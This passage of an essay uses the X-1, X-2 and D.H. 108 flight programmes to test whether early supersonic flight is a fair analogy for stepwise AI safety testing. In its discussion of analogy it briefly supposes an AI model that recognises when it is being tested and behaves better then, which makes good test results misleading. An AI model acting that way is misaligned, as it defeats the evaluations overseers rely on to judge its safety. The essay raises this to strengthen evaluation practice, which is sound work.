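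By then, the Air Force was adding instruments to its X-1 to match the NACA's. Its team had reached Mach 1 without detailed measurements but needed them to explain what had happened there, and designers needed them too. Later fighters such as the F-86E had adjustable stabilizers, and the F-100A had a horizontal tail that moved as a single piece. But detailed transonic data could not protect the F-100A from inertia coupling, which was a different problem.

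The delay did little harm because Yeager had already answered the Army's urgent question. It might have been much more harmful if the NACA had been working alone. Peebles describes a plan from early 1947 in which the NACA would not fly beyond Mach 1 until a third phase, using the X-3 and another aircraft that was never built. The X-3 first flew in October 1952, and its engines were too weak to take it past Mach 1 in level flight. The NACA would probably have changed its plan before then, but its caution could have delayed supersonic flight by years. The Army's fast programme used the NACA's analysis, and the NACA's slower programme benefited from Yeager's result, so neither shows how well its pace would have worked by itself.

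### Which programmes people remember

The three accidents appear here because they were accidents, and the X-1 attracts attention because it succeeded, so these four cases do not show how often stepwise programmes fail. Their success rate of one in four reflects only how the cases were chosen.

Suppose someone thinks stepwise programmes are equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 50%. If a programme picked at random succeeds, that person should become only about 64% confident in the higher rate, because a success is 1.8 times as likely under it. But if the X-1 came up only because people like to tell stories about successes, the person's confidence should stay at 50%, because people would have had a success to talk about under either rate.

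A proper count would need a list of programmes chosen without regard to how they ended, and a rule for what counts as a failure. Explosions before launch destroyed the third X-1, one of the two X-2s and, in August 1955, the X-1A. These explosions were unrelated to the size of a speed increase, but they were part of the risk of flying such aircraft repeatedly.

Near-accidents make the count even harder, because people may remember them as triumphs. Yeager set a speed record on the flight in which his X-1A tumbled. Officials announced the record at an anniversary dinner, and he won the Harmon Trophy. On 6 September 1948, Derry became the first person to fly faster than sound in Britain. He had reached Mach 0.91 to 0.95 on earlier flights and planned to stop at 0.96 that day, but the D.H. 108's nose dropped past the vertical. He could not move the elevons even with both hands, and the aircraft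 went through Mach 1 out of control.

Derry regained control at a lower altitude, probably because the denser air slowed the aircraft. The team then approached Mach 1 more slowly, but he lost control again when he reached it in March 1949. A list of aviation records would include both as supersonic flights by a stepwise programme, although neither went as planned.

AI developers have the same problem with their own history. A model that passes its tests and causes no known harm seems to show that the tests work, but it may never have been dangerous. To learn how well the tests work, a developer would need to count the dangerous models that passed and the harmless ones that failed, and both are hard to identify.

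### When an analogy carries weight

The third premise is an argument from analogy. In *Models and Analogies in Science*, published in the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of two things into those they share, those on which they differ, and those whose status is unknown. We use an analogy to predict the unknown features, but shared features support a prediction only if they are connected, usually as causes, to the feature being predicted. The X-1 and the largest AI models both come from expensive, secretive projects with rivals, but those similarities did not make the X-1's stepwise approach work.

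Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) requires anyone arguing by analogy to state how the features are connected in the known case, then give a reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. A difference that breaks the connection defeats the argument, however many similarities remain.

Mattson's wind-tunnel tests relied on a strong analogy between the X-1 and a model one-sixteenth its size. He knew from aerodynamic theory which features had to match. The shape and Mach number matched, but the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity, was about 1.2 million for the model and several times higher for the aircraft. Engineers knew about this difference and roughly which results it might distort. Nobody has a comparable theory of what must match before a result from one AI model applies to a stronger one, let alone before a result from an aircraft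 applies to an AI model.

For the X-1, the connection was roughly that instruments recorded trouble at one speed, or the pilot felt it in the controls, while he could still slow down. This depended on the air behaving the same way whether or not anyone was testing. If an AI model recognises a test and behaves better during it, a good result may have nothing to do with how the model behaves elsewhere. The connection then no longer holds, which is a critical difference by Bartha's standard.

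The analogy with the X-1 may hold fairly well if a model is too weak to recognise a test, or if testers only need to find out whether it can break into a computer when it tries to. The analogy is weakest when the evidence for safety is a capable model's good behaviour.

Most published comparisons between AI and aviation make a different argument. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, draws on aerospace and other industries for auditing practices that AI companies could adopt, such as design checklists, traceable records and systematic analysis of how each part might fail. These practices come from a mature industry that has investigated accidents for decades. They may well be worth copying, but modern aviation's safety record comes from flying well-understood aircraft under regulation, and the X-1 was neither well understood nor regulated in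 that way.

### A precedent without a probability

Supporters of the comparison can drop the claim that the X-1 makes success likely and argue instead that a precedent is useful as a source of questions to ask and procedures to try, even if it provides no evidence about the odds. This seems right, and on this view the accidents are at least as useful as the success.

Everest's record speed in the X-2 was beyond the range that the programme had measured in detail, which suggests that evaluators should check whether detailed measurements have kept up with the highest level reached. An AI developer could develop the same gap if it released three models in a row, ran its most thorough tests only on the first, and treated the other two as proof that nothing had changed.

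The D.H. 108 is a reason to look for untested combinations. A developer may have tested a model with strong hacking skills in isolation and given a weaker model internet access, but never studied a strong model with internet access. A model might also behave well in testers' short tasks but go wrong in a long one during ordinary use, just as inertia coupling meant that an aircraft could fly straight at a speed where it could not safely roll.

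A developer could use the X-1A case to ask what would make it obey a warning that arrives just before a deadline. Holtoner's answer for the X-2 was a fixed limit, set before the flight. A limit would not have been enough by itself, since Yeager had broken one in 1947, but it would have given Apt a reason to shut the engine down early.

These questions still need answers from evidence about AI. A limit that suits a rocket aircraft may not suit a training run, and a developer has to test the procedure on models to find out. The X-1 is also only one possible source of questions. Developers could draw some of the same ones from drug trials and nuclear engineering, along with others that test pilots never had to ask. A team that learned only from aviation might forget to ask whether a model could recognise that it was being tested.

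A single case can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Some engineers doubted that a piloted aircraft could pass Mach 1, and Yeager proved them wrong in one flight. His programme also shows that a team can sometimes advance safely beyond the range of its reliable predictions. Anyone who argues that AI developers could never do this has to explain why the X-1 is different, and the critical differences between the two may provide that explanation. The X-2 refutes the claim that a correct forecast and a well-briefed pilot are enough to keep a flight safe.
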